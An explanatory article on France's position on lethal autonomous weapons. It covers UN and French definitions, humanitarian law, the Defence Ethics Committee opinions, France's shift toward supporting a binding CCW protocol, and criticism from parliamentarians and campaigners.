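# France's position on lethal autonomous weapons and its critics

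## What are lethal autonomous weapons, and where are rules for them negotiated?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS, or SALA in French) is, in the broad sense diplomats use at the United Nations, a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and France helped to start those talks. The French government says that it will never field "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, a category much narrower than the UN one, and that it will keep weapons that use autonomy under human command. Campaigners, researchers and some members of parliament object to where France draws the line between the two, or to how little of its policy France has been willing to make legally binding.

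### What it means for a weapon to select a target

Engaging a target means using force against it. Selecting one is harder to define, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no authoritative account of what it involves. The usual assumption is that a person, not the machine, decides what kind of target to attack. The person gives the weapon a target profile, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of armoured vehicle, and switches it on. The weapon then compares its sensor data with the profile and strikes when the two match. The user will therefore probably not know which object or person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that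 promotes the law of war.

Diplomats call selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions", and autonomy in a weapon's other functions does not make it a lethal autonomous weapon. The category therefore excludes a missile that steers itself to a target the pilot has picked, and software that recommends targets to human staff. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, note that the UN wording would not cover Israel's reported use of such software in Gaza. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *What are LAWS?* that a weapon can qualify without artificial intelligence, because pre-defined rules can be enough.

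The latest official characterisation of LAWS comes from the final report that government experts meeting under the CCW adopted on 4 September 2026. It describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari considers this wording a mixed success, largely because of the word "capable". Modern forces link many sensors and computers to many weapons, so the wording, read literally, might cover a sensor that is merely able to supply data for a strike.

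Before the adoption without a vote that evening, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put his own reading on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system is a LAWS depends on its capability, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. He also addressed how far a human's prior instructions take a weapon out of the category, which matters a good deal for the French position. He said that if a commander tells a weapon to look for tanks, it remains a LAWS because the system still works out which objects to hit. He implied that it is not a LAWS if the commander has picked out one particular formation of tanks.

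Three weapons show how wide the field is. A mine explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off. The ICRC counts it as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, though it is debatable whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything, and drafts of the UN wording left room to exclude some types of system. The Phalanx, an American naval gun in service since 1980, searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, judges which are threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, with no operator input during the engagement. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. Either an operator on the ground or the drone's own sensors may find the target, so one drone may meet the definition while another that looks like it does not.

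Military writers often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine may search for and suggest targets, but it cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved one. The US Defense Department's "semi-autonomous" category, for weapons that engage only targets or target groups an operator has selected, comes close to this. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as with a supervised Phalanx. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Most mines work this way, and so does a loitering munition that finds targets with its own sensors and has no radio link home.

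These labels have no legal force, and they can mislead. A supervised gun is still a LAWS in the UN sense if it can select and attack targets without its supervisor, and the ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time. An operator described as "on the loop" may also have little real control, because they have only a few seconds to veto a strike and are used to trusting the screen.

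### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons like any others. The CCW's member states reaffirmed this in 2019, and even governments that want no new rules accept it. Three IHL rules matter most here.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Autonomy makes this harder because a target profile captures shape, heat or movement, while a soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes a protected person within seconds. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander using an autonomous weapon must weigh harm against advantage without knowing which target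 it will strike or who will be nearby. The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful. If the weapon is unsupervised, there may be no one to verify the target or call off the attack once it is active.

A further duty applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Machine learning makes this duty harder to fulfil because reviewers examine one version of a system whose behaviour may later change. The article binds only parties to the protocol, which include France but not Türkiye or the United States.

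Lawyers disagree about how much human judgement these rules require, and when. The ICRC holds that people must make all the legal assessments, and that they can only do so before activation, since afterwards the machine acts alone. The commander must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That is only feasible if someone has tightly limited the targets, the area and the duration. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a military objective while it carries troops but stops being one when it goes back to carrying passengers. A warship does not change status in this way.

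Sari disagrees about the timing. He argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual object under attack and lasts until someone or something has identified that object, so a commander cannot fully discharge the duty by switching the weapon on. If he is right, the machine has to do some of the checking, which is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that no one may delegate legal assessments to a machine. A human decision to launch the weapon would also not settle whether an attack was lawful.

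### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a framework convention with general provisions, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States can add more protocols, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Each state consents to each protocol separately. The convention has 128 parties, but only 111 of them had accepted the ban on blinding lasers by March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

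The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Critics of the CCW see this as its main defect. Its defenders answer that the major military powers take part in it, and that rules those powers reject would not limit the most important arsenals.

France played a large part in putting autonomous weapons on the agenda there. It chaired the parties' annual meeting in November 2013, and its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, secured agreement on a first round of informal expert talks, which he chaired in May 2014. In 2016 the parties decided to replace the informal talks with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group began work in 2017 and, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes, its reports also require consensus. Despite the group's name, its members are mostly diplomats, military officers and government lawyers who speak for their states.

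The GGE discussed principles for years before the parties gave it a more specific mandate in 2023, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the contents while leaving open whether they would ever be binding. In den Bosch combined the proposals he received into a single draft, the "rolling text", and revised it over three years of negotiation, with thirty days of formal meetings and many informal ones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version from December that year, included prohibitions on using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. States were also to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by restricting the types of target, the duration and the area, and by preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own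 mission parameters without human intervention.

Much of that restates existing law in more operational terms, as the ICRC noted in its August 2026 comments on the draft final report. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a provision from earlier drafts that limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It nonetheless judged the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The group then made further changes before adopting its report on 4 September. The transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint a week later that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions. The adopted elements, which are not legally binding, went to that conference in November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons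 end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree there on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

### Three forms that rules could take

Behind the phrase "without prejudging its nature" lies a choice between three kinds of instrument.

A political declaration is a public promise. A state that signs one and breaks it may face embarrassment and pressure from its allies, but it has broken no law. Governments can agree on a declaration quickly, and some will sign one even though they would refuse a treaty.

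A CCW protocol would legally bind every state that consents to it. Those states would have to obey its prohibitions, train and equip their forces accordingly, and answer to other parties for violations. Because the CCW parties must first adopt the text by consensus, opponents can weaken or block the draft, and they can still decline to join if it passes.

States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate a separate treaty, either among themselves or through the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. Campaigners point to the conventions on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing states concluded outside the CCW. Such a treaty binds its parties as firmly as a CCW protocol would, but it does not bind states that stay out. Those states also cannot veto it, so it might well come into force without the United States, Russia or China.

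Most proposals for a binding instrument, in either forum, follow a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the others. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for such a treaty by 2026. Governments that support this approach can still disagree completely about which weapons to prohibit.

### The camps

Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. Russia adds that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye joined the September consensus but insisted that the GGE's work must not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria and many states in Latin America and elsewhere want a treaty soon. In September 2026, China and the United Kingdom asked for a new mandate within the CCW but did not commit to a treaty. A group between these positions is ready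 to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text. Forty-two states, including France and Germany, signed a joint paper on the text (Group of CCW states, 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties, which is enough to win a vote but far short of consensus.

The last count comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of NGOs that has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on systems that target people and on those that humans cannot meaningfully control, with binding rules for the rest. Its French members are among the most persistent critics of their government. During the November conference, the coalition published a second figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures measure different things,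 because a state can be ready to negotiate an "instrument" on the basis of the GGE's text without agreeing that the result should be legally binding, and a state outside the CCW can support a binding treaty without having any say in Geneva.

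## Which autonomous weapons does France reject, and which does it keep?

France rejects weapons that can rewrite their own instructions, but it keeps weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, as long as commanders have set the instructions and the weapons cannot depart from them. France therefore accepts much of what diplomats in Geneva call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The fullest statement of this line is the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (29 April 2021). The committee advises the armed forces minister, who appoints its eighteen members. In 2021 they included generals, defence engineers, lawyers, academics and the head of a bank. The government had already renounced LAWS before it asked for advice. In April 2019 the minister, Florence Parly, promised that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day".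 The committee had to work out exactly what France had given up and what it could still build.

### A weapon that changes its own rules

The Defence Ethics Committee's inquiry excluded remotely operated aircraft such as the Reaper drone, software that only advises a human, and simple automatic devices. A sea mine that detects a warship, for example, has one main sensor and one reaction, so in the committee's view it makes no decision.

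That left weapons whose software performs what the committee calls critical functions, which are identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. The UN's list is shorter. A LAWS, in the French sense, is a weapon of this kind whose programming makes it "capable of changing its own rules of operation", especially its rules for engaging targets, so that it can go outside the framework of use set for it. It must also be able to make decisions and act on them "without any assessment of the situation" by human commanders. In military usage, assessing the situation means weighing every factor that affects the position and deciding what to do.

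The committee's definition requires both conditions, which narrows the category considerably. The committee does not count a weapon as a LAWS if it attacks without human approval but follows rules it cannot change. In 2020, two members of parliament, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, had proposed a broader definition, covering any weapon able to choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment. The committee quoted their definition but adopted its own.

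The committee wrote that behind every program are people who define the rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". A fully autonomous weapon is therefore one whose designers have allowed it to depart from its instructions. The French forces' doctrine centre goes further and describes a machine that is not subordinate to the chain of command and that nobody can control or switch off. The committee noted that such systems "do not yet exist", though it thought them possible in the medium term.

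### The grounds for refusing it

The Defence Ethics Committee gave four grounds for the renunciation. One was that a LAWS would break the chain of command, because it would act on decisions that nobody in the chain had taken. Another was that it would violate the constitutional principle of free disposal of the armed forces, which the committee derived from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the French Constitution. Those articles put the forces at the service of the president and the government, who cannot freely direct a weapon that sets its own objectives.

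The remaining grounds are IHL and military ethics. The committee found no assurance that a LAWS would comply with IHL, and gave the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not always resolve this dilemma the same way, so it is hard to see what a programmer should write. The committee also held that LAWS would betray the honour, dignity, restraint and humanity to which French soldiers commit themselves, and might cause an "identity crisis" in the ranks.

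These grounds do not all support the same line. The arguments from command and the Constitution apply specifically to weapons that change their own rules. But the armed person with a child's face is equally a problem for a weapon with fixed rules if it attacks people without human approval. The committee dealt with that problem through conditions on use and did not rule out weapons that target people.

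Its refusal of LAWS covers manufacture and export as well as use. It does not cover research, which the committee wanted France to continue, partly to defend itself against other countries' LAWS.

### What a partially autonomous weapon must satisfy

The English label "partially autonomous" is slightly misleading. The French original, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), refers to weapons "integrating autonomy" that remain under human mastery, a name that doesn't limit how much autonomy they have. The limits are in the definition, which restricts how the weapons may use their autonomy. Commanders must first assess the situation and can then, on their own responsibility, assign the weapon tasks that include engagement, within limits of space and time. The weapon must also have safeguards or inherent features that prevent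 failures and misuse and stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess and to report.

The committee saw large benefits in such weapons, among them faster reactions to missiles and swarms, more precise strikes and less danger to soldiers. It attached conditions under five headings: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. The ones that matter most here concern command:

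- For each mission, commanders must set the target, the limits in space and time, and the rules of engagement.
- The weapon must never be able to depart from this framework unless the chain of command intervenes.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets during a mission or cancel it.
- However urgent the situation, the chain of command must explicitly validate any new framework.
- One weapon may not give another a mission that exceeds the original framework without the same validation.

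The other conditions include training, legal review throughout the weapon's life, technical qualification of the critical functions, and emergency deactivation "if necessary".

Neither definition covers a weapon with fixed rules but no limits on where or for how long it may search for targets. It is not a LAWS because it does not change its rules, and it is not partially autonomous because it lacks those limits. The committee's conditions would forbid its use, but it would not belong to the category that France has renounced.

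### From the ministry to the UN

The ministry published the opinion, and in May 2021 Parly declared that France would always say no to killer robots. She described these as machines that would act "in a fully autonomous way" and escape any human control. Her description matches the committee's narrow category.

France presented the distinction to the GGE in September in *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), a working paper that cites the committee's recommendations as its basis. France defined fully autonomous weapons as those that act "without any form of human supervision or dependence on a command chain", either by setting their own objectives or by modifying their programme or mission without human validation. This definition is narrower still, because it might not cover a weapon that rewrote its mission while an officer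 watched.

France proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons. The proposal did not rule out exporting them, which the committee had also wanted to refuse. For partially autonomous weapons, each state would adopt national measures on legal review, testing, training, accountability and human control. France based its later treaty proposals on this two-part structure.

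### Whether a person must approve every strike

The Defence Ethics Committee's opinion lists engagement among the tasks that commanders can assign to the machine, in both the French original and the translation. It describes human control as "supervising high-level goals rather than directly monitoring" what the weapon does in combat. It leaves commanders to define the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context.

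Two further passages also indicate that a weapon can count as partially autonomous without human approval for each strike. When the committee discusses accidents with partially autonomous weapons, it cites the Phalanx naval gun, which fires without human intervention, and contrasts it with systems that "require a prior decision to open fire". Its checklist for legal reviewers also includes the question whether a new system should be able to open fire without human intervention, and if so, whether on enemies or only on enemy systems. The committee would have no reason to include this question if approval were compulsory. Commanders may still require approval for each strike.

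French politicians often suggest that a human must approve any attack. President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that a human being had to give "the green light". *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes*, by the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich (2026), cites the 2021 opinion and says that partially autonomous weapons are admissible when a human makes the final decision to engage. In the debate printed with the report, Aurélien Saintoul of the left-wing party La France insoumise said that under French doctrine no weapon works without a "human in the loop". Pribetich and Saintoul may be right about current French practice, but neither describes what the opinion says. Pribetich also told his colleagues that a remotely guided missile is a partially autonomous weapon, whereas the committee had left remotely operated systems out altogether.

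France's 2021 paper requires humans to "make critical decisions over the use of force". This could mean deciding on every strike, but it more probably means deciding to launch the mission and setting the rules that govern it, because the same paper allows commanders to assign engagement to the weapon.

### An illustration: the drone that hunts tanks

If a commander orders a drone to search a set area for one hour and strike any tank it recognises, and nobody intervenes after launch, the drone is a LAWS under the broad UN characterisation. The chair of the GGE said this of almost the same case.

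Under the French definition, the drone is not fully autonomous, because the commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the duration, and the drone can't change any of them. If it has the required safeguards, it is a partially autonomous weapon and France may use it. It would fall into the category France renounces only if it decided, for example, to attack fuel trucks as well or to search the next valley, and did so without anyone's approval.

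Suppose a person approves each of a drone's strikes over a radio link, and then the enemy jams the link. Whether France would reject the drone depends on what the drone does next.

| After the jamming | Broad UN sense | French sense |
|---|---|---|
| It returns, waits or destroys itself | Not a LAWS, since it can never strike without approval | Permitted |
| It goes on striking tanks, as its orders provide | A LAWS | Partially autonomous, so permitted on conditions |
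| It goes on striking tanks although its orders require approval, because its software lets it drop that rule | A LAWS | Fully autonomous, so renounced |

If the chair is right that a weapon's capability determines whether it is a LAWS in the UN sense, a drone that can continue on its own is one even while the link works and a person approves every strike. Under the French definition, two drones could behave identically over the battlefield and still be classified differently because of a sentence in the order.

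The opinion supports the middle row of the table, though not as the only option. The Defence Ethics Committee lists self-destruction on loss of contact among the possible safeguards. But it also reproduces the doctrine centre's definition of a "semi-autonomous" system, which after an unintended break in contact must keep strictly to the last framework it received. That may mean returning to base, waiting or completing the mission. The committee acknowledges that the ICRC would call some of these systems autonomous.

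French naval thinking also includes falling back on autonomy when the communication link fails. In *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes*, an article for the strategic studies foundation FMES, Jean-François Pelliard names three means of control: limits on the mission, justified trust in the machine, and a human veto. He thinks at least two are necessary. He writes that limits on the mission make it acceptable for a normally remote-controlled drone to operate autonomously once it loses contact. Jamming removes the veto, so control then depends on the mission limits and on trust. Pelliard admits that such trust only extends so far, since a system trained to recognise threats off Toulon will not be suited to the port of Abu Dhabi.

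### Renouncing what nobody wants

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who was a member of the committee and ran the ministry's research institute, raised the obvious objection in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (War on the Rocks, 2021) that France may be defining LAWS as something nobody ever wanted, and so making the realistic weapons respectable. He called the concern legitimate. He also strengthens it by saying that a weapon able to set its own rules would be unpredictable and hence "militarily useless". The existing weapons he would classify as partially autonomous include the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, which are much closer to what campaigners worry about.

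Jeangène Vilmer replies that the debate had treated autonomy as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees. In his view, the committee set the extreme case aside to move attention to the weapons that matter, whose legitimacy depends on the conditions. This is a fair defence of the committee's motives, but it also implies that France gives up very little by renouncing the extreme case, and that any real restraint must come from the conditions. In 2021 those conditions were an advisory committee's recommendations, which France proposed to turn into national measures.

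A better reply, found in the opinion itself, is that the forbidden category may not stay empty. A weapon that learns during a mission could begin to operate outside its framework even if no designer intended it to. The Defence Ethics Committee therefore advised using machine learning only offline, between missions. But it also wrote that partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS) may carry learning software "capable of changing their own or another PALWS' rules during a mission", provided that the chain of command prevails. This gives permitted weapons the ability that defines forbidden ones, so only human validation separates the two categories. The committee left the conditions for learning during a mission to be specified later.

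### Building up to the line

Pribetich makes a different complaint in his June 2026 report, that the French criterion is too formal and easy to get around. A threshold gives states a reason to build weapons that stop just short of it and that they can quickly make more autonomous. He expects they would make that change in a war. He compares this with nuclear threshold states, but grants that the analogy is imperfect.

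The Defence Ethics Committee partly anticipated this problem. It said that the distinction needs technical and organisational safeguards as well as proper use, and that any change to a weapon's field of employment must go through a regulated process. A weapon built so that it cannot alter its rules is harder to convert than one whose operators only promise to stop it from doing so, but the state that wants to convert the weapon also controls the safeguards. The committee also declined to rule out "exceptional cases" in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage and be acceptable to commanders.

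Pribetich's argument works against any threshold, including his own test of real human control. A state could build a drone that waits for approval, then remove that requirement with a software update. This is a reason for verification more than for a different definition. The French threshold also doesn't cover the change he fears most, because a state that stops asking humans to approve each strike is only switching from one permitted mode to another.

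### Turning the automation up and down

In early 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee issued a broader opinion on military AI, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), with nine principles and twelve recommendations. In parliament, Constance Le Grip, of the presidential party, said it had twelve principles, and Pribetich said it had six, the number in the 2021 opinion. Most of the opinion concerns testing, data, training and responsibility, and the committee warned against confusing military AI with autonomous weapons, a much smaller field.

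Adjustable automation is the contentious part. Under Principle 8, human decision-making depends on context, such as whether the environment is hostile, and is subject to the commander's assessment of the situation. Recommendation 6 is that AI should, where appropriate, let commanders and their delegates vary the level of automation of "certain functions". The Defence Ethics Committee had in mind saturation attacks and high-intensity combat, where forces that automate too little may react too slowly. It kept some limits, including that humans remain responsible without exception and that, when AI supplies material for a decision, only humans may accept or refuse the risk.

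Saintoul thinks this reopens an option the committee ruled out in 2021. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026), he said the first opinion had excluded autonomy, while the second prepares the way for what armaments engineers sometimes call "autonomy contracts", which raise problems very close to those of LAWS. Pribetich, who supported Saintoul's amendment to cite the newer opinion, saw continuity between the two opinions.

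The texts support Pribetich's reading better. The 2021 opinion excluded only weapons that change their own rules, and it already let commanders choose the degree of control for each context. The 2025 opinion adds the advice to build this adjustment into the technology and to let delegates use it, possibly in the middle of a battle. The best answer to Saintoul is that a human still chooses the setting, and that under the 2021 conditions the chain of command must explicitly validate any new framework, however urgent the situation. But his worry still applies in another form, because the French position allows even the highest autonomy setting if people choose it.

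In the same Assemblée nationale debate, Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green deputy, made a more modest criticism that is harder to answer. He said French doctrine is not clear enough about weapons whose automation varies with circumstances. The committee could reply that it advises on principles and that the doctrine for each weapon should spell out the conditions and limits, as it recommended in 2021. But the committee did not say which functions commanders may automate further under pressure, or whether a ship's crew allowed to let a gun fire by itself at incoming missiles may also let it fire by itself at people.

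## Does France still oppose a binding treaty?

France no longer opposes a binding treaty. Since at least 2024, it has officially supported a legally binding protocol to the CCW that would prohibit the weapons it calls fully autonomous and regulate other autonomous weapons. Its first proposal, in 2017, would not have been binding, and it still takes part in talks that may not produce binding rules.

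### Declarations and pledges, 2017 to 2019

When the GGE first met in November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration in which governments would affirm that humans should make the ultimate decisions about lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. A code of conduct would follow, and a committee of technical experts would keep diplomats informed about the technology. None of this would have had legal force, and even the code would have been only politically binding.

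The proposal was a compromise between governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted no new rules. It also suited France, whose diplomats had already called a preventive ban premature. Descriptions of France as "against a ban" date from these years, when they were accurate.

The best-known French pledges come from the same period. In March 2018 President Macron told *Wired* that he was "dead against" letting machines decide to kill. In her "Terminator" speech of April 2019, Parly said France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. Taken literally, Macron's words rule out far more weapons than Parly's, and French diplomats have followed Parly's version. Both pledges were national policy, which a later government could reverse without breaking any law.

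The GGE agreed only on principles. The Dutch peace organisation PAX (2019) records that the group's 2018 report included ten possible guiding principles, among them that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that humans must retain responsibility. In 2019 the CCW parties agreed on eleven non-binding principles, which France still wants any future instrument to reaffirm.

### A ban without a legal form

By 2021 France wanted states to commit to giving up fully autonomous weapons and to adopt national measures for other autonomous weapons. It proposed this version of the two-tier approach in a working paper that year. France and Germany also submitted a joint outline for a "normative and operational framework", a phrase from the GGE's mandate that does not specify whether the rules would be legally binding.

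More European states then joined France in submitting papers. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) submitted a joint paper to contribute to the GGE's report for that year and to possible consensus recommendations. In March 2024 France presented another joint paper with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway.

It is unclear what in the proposals of 2021 and 2022 would have been legally binding. States can "commit" themselves in a treaty or in a press release, and recommendations in a GGE report are not binding. France had decided which weapons it wanted all states to renounce, but it had not yet said that they should be legally required to do so.

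### What France would put in a protocol

In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting states' views at the General Assembly's request, France (2024) wrote that it "supports the negotiation and adoption of an Additional Protocol" to the CCW. Such a protocol would be legally binding. Earlier in the submission, France had written less firmly that an instrument "could" take this form.

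The submission's annex reproduces the elements that the seven states had proposed in March. They start from a broad definition of LAWS, close to the usual UN one, but leave out remotely operated weapons, automated systems, and autonomy in minor functions such as holding altitude. The instrument would then prohibit four kinds of LAWS:

- those that are inherently indiscriminate, or "incapable of distinguishing between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants hors de combat", meaning fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight;
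- those whose effects users cannot limit, anticipate and control as IHL requires;
- those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command;
- those of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

Only the third item, which covers fully autonomous weapons, is specifically French. The others largely apply existing IHL to autonomous weapons, and the seven governments wrote that weapons unable to comply with IHL are "de facto prohibited". France also considers fully autonomous weapons de facto prohibited, because they offer no lasting assurance of compliance. On France's reading, the prohibitions would therefore mostly confirm existing law. They would still have some use, since no IHL rule mentions weapons that rewrite their own missions, and a government that wanted such a weapon could currently argue that the law allows it.

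The first item may prohibit more than French doctrine does. The Defence Ethics Committee would allow, on conditions, a drone that hunts soldiers according to fixed rules, but the annex seems to prohibit such a drone if it cannot tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering. France may not have intended this. Its summary of the prohibitions in the body of the submission keeps "inherently indiscriminate" but omits the words about telling people apart.

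The regulatory half is less strict. The instrument would "call on" states to assess and test their weapons, train operators, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and preserve human control throughout a weapon's life. Humans would have to be able to approve any substantial change to a mission. States would also guard against bias, loss of control and diversion to terrorists, and create legal means to investigate war crimes committed with such weapons. They would share good practice voluntarily. The outline does not provide for inspections or any other outside check on compliance.

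Treaties usually impose duties with the word "shall", while resolutions use "call on". The annex is an outline, and negotiators could strengthen its wording. As written, though, a French protocol would firmly prohibit weapons that France does not want but place much looser obligations on states for the weapons France intends to use.

France also revived the technical committee from the 2017 proposal. Independent experts would report to the CCW parties on new developments, and the parties could then adopt further measures as needed.

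### "Renounce and prohibit"

A later French text is less explicit. In WP.15, a working paper of 15 November 2024 for the CCW parties' annual meeting, France (2024) wrote that states should undertake to "renounce and prohibit" LAWS that cannot be used in accordance with IHL, which in its view are the fully autonomous systems. It wrote that other autonomous weapons "do not call for a ban" but for national measures to ensure that states respect IHL.

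"Prohibit" is stronger than the "commit" of 2021, but France did not say in WP.15 whether the prohibition should come from a treaty or from each state's own law, and it did not mention a protocol on LAWS. Someone who read only that paper could conclude that France wanted a joint promise on one set of weapons and national discretion over the rest.

The government removed the doubt within a month. Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from La France insoumise, had asked the foreign minister in a written question, *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2024), what France would do to obtain an international treaty banning the use of autonomous weapons, and whether it would accept a forum other than the CCW. The ministry replied on 10 December that France was among the countries with an ambitious approach and supported negotiating a legally binding ("juridiquement contraignant")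 additional protocol.

The ministry backed a narrower treaty than the one Le Gall asked about. Le Gall objected to weapons that leave the choice of target and the decision to strike to a machine, which is roughly the broad UN sense of LAWS. The ministry offered a binding renunciation of fully autonomous systems only, with measures to ensure that the others comply with IHL. It also insisted on negotiating within the CCW, as the only forum that could produce rules acceptable to the states able to build such weapons. Russia could block a binding text there, and in the same answer the ministry called Russia openly obstructive.

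### How France voted in New York

The UN General Assembly has taken up the subject alongside the CCW, in non-binding resolutions. France supported the first, 78/241 of December 2023, which stressed that the problem was urgent and led to the Secretary-General's request for views.

France also voted for the 2024 resolution, 79/62, which Austria and other states sponsored and which opened consultations in New York. According to the ministry's reply to Le Gall, France took an active part in negotiating the text and helped reach a compromise that won it wider support. The ministry said the consultations had to help the GGE complete its mandate and must not become a parallel process or draw experts and resources away from Geneva. It feared that Russia would use them as a pretext to paralyse the GGE further.

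France's vote on Resolution 80/57 of 2025 is unconfirmed. The two earlier votes show that France was willing to have the Assembly discuss autonomous weapons, but not that it would negotiate a treaty there.

### Paris in February, Geneva in September

France continued to use political declarations after it came to support a protocol. On 11 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, it launched a declaration on maintaining human control over weapons that use AI. According to France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a submission to the UN on military AI, the central pledge is that states will not authorise a life-and-death decision by an autonomous weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Twenty-eight countries supported the declaration.

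This is close to what France and Germany proposed in 2017, but with a clearer commitment and fewer participants. It has no legal force and covers only the narrow French category.

In the same submission, France warned against overly broad bans on research and argued that it needs to understand weapons its adversaries might use, even if it would not use them itself. For military AI in general, it prioritized applying existing law through voluntary guiding principles. Its support for binding rules is therefore limited to LAWS. France also asked for a new GGE mandate after 2026.

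In 2025 France also worked on the GGE's text with ten European partners, in a joint paper on the human element. It did not join the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and eight other countries in proposing draft articles based on IHL. The disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will lists those articles in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

On 5 September 2025 France joined a cross-regional statement that Brazil read out at the GGE. The signatories called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said they were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW. Counts of the signatories vary because the list changed between September and November. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 42 states, made up of 39 parties to the convention, including France and Brazil, and three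 observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. When the Group of CCW states submitted the text as a working paper for the parties' meeting in November, it had 44 names. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed.

The statement went further than France's earlier positions by endorsing a particular text and a move to negotiations. But the signatories asked for "an instrument" without saying it had to be legally binding. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Moyes (2025) criticised the UK for staying out and called joining the statement "a very low level of ask". He works for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty. He also thought it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

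### The text that came out of 2026

The GGE held its last two sessions under the old mandate in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair skipped general statements and took delegates straight to the draft. At the second session he told them their positions were "largely known or even well known", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It is unclear what France argued about individual paragraphs, but it judged the result the following week, at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference.

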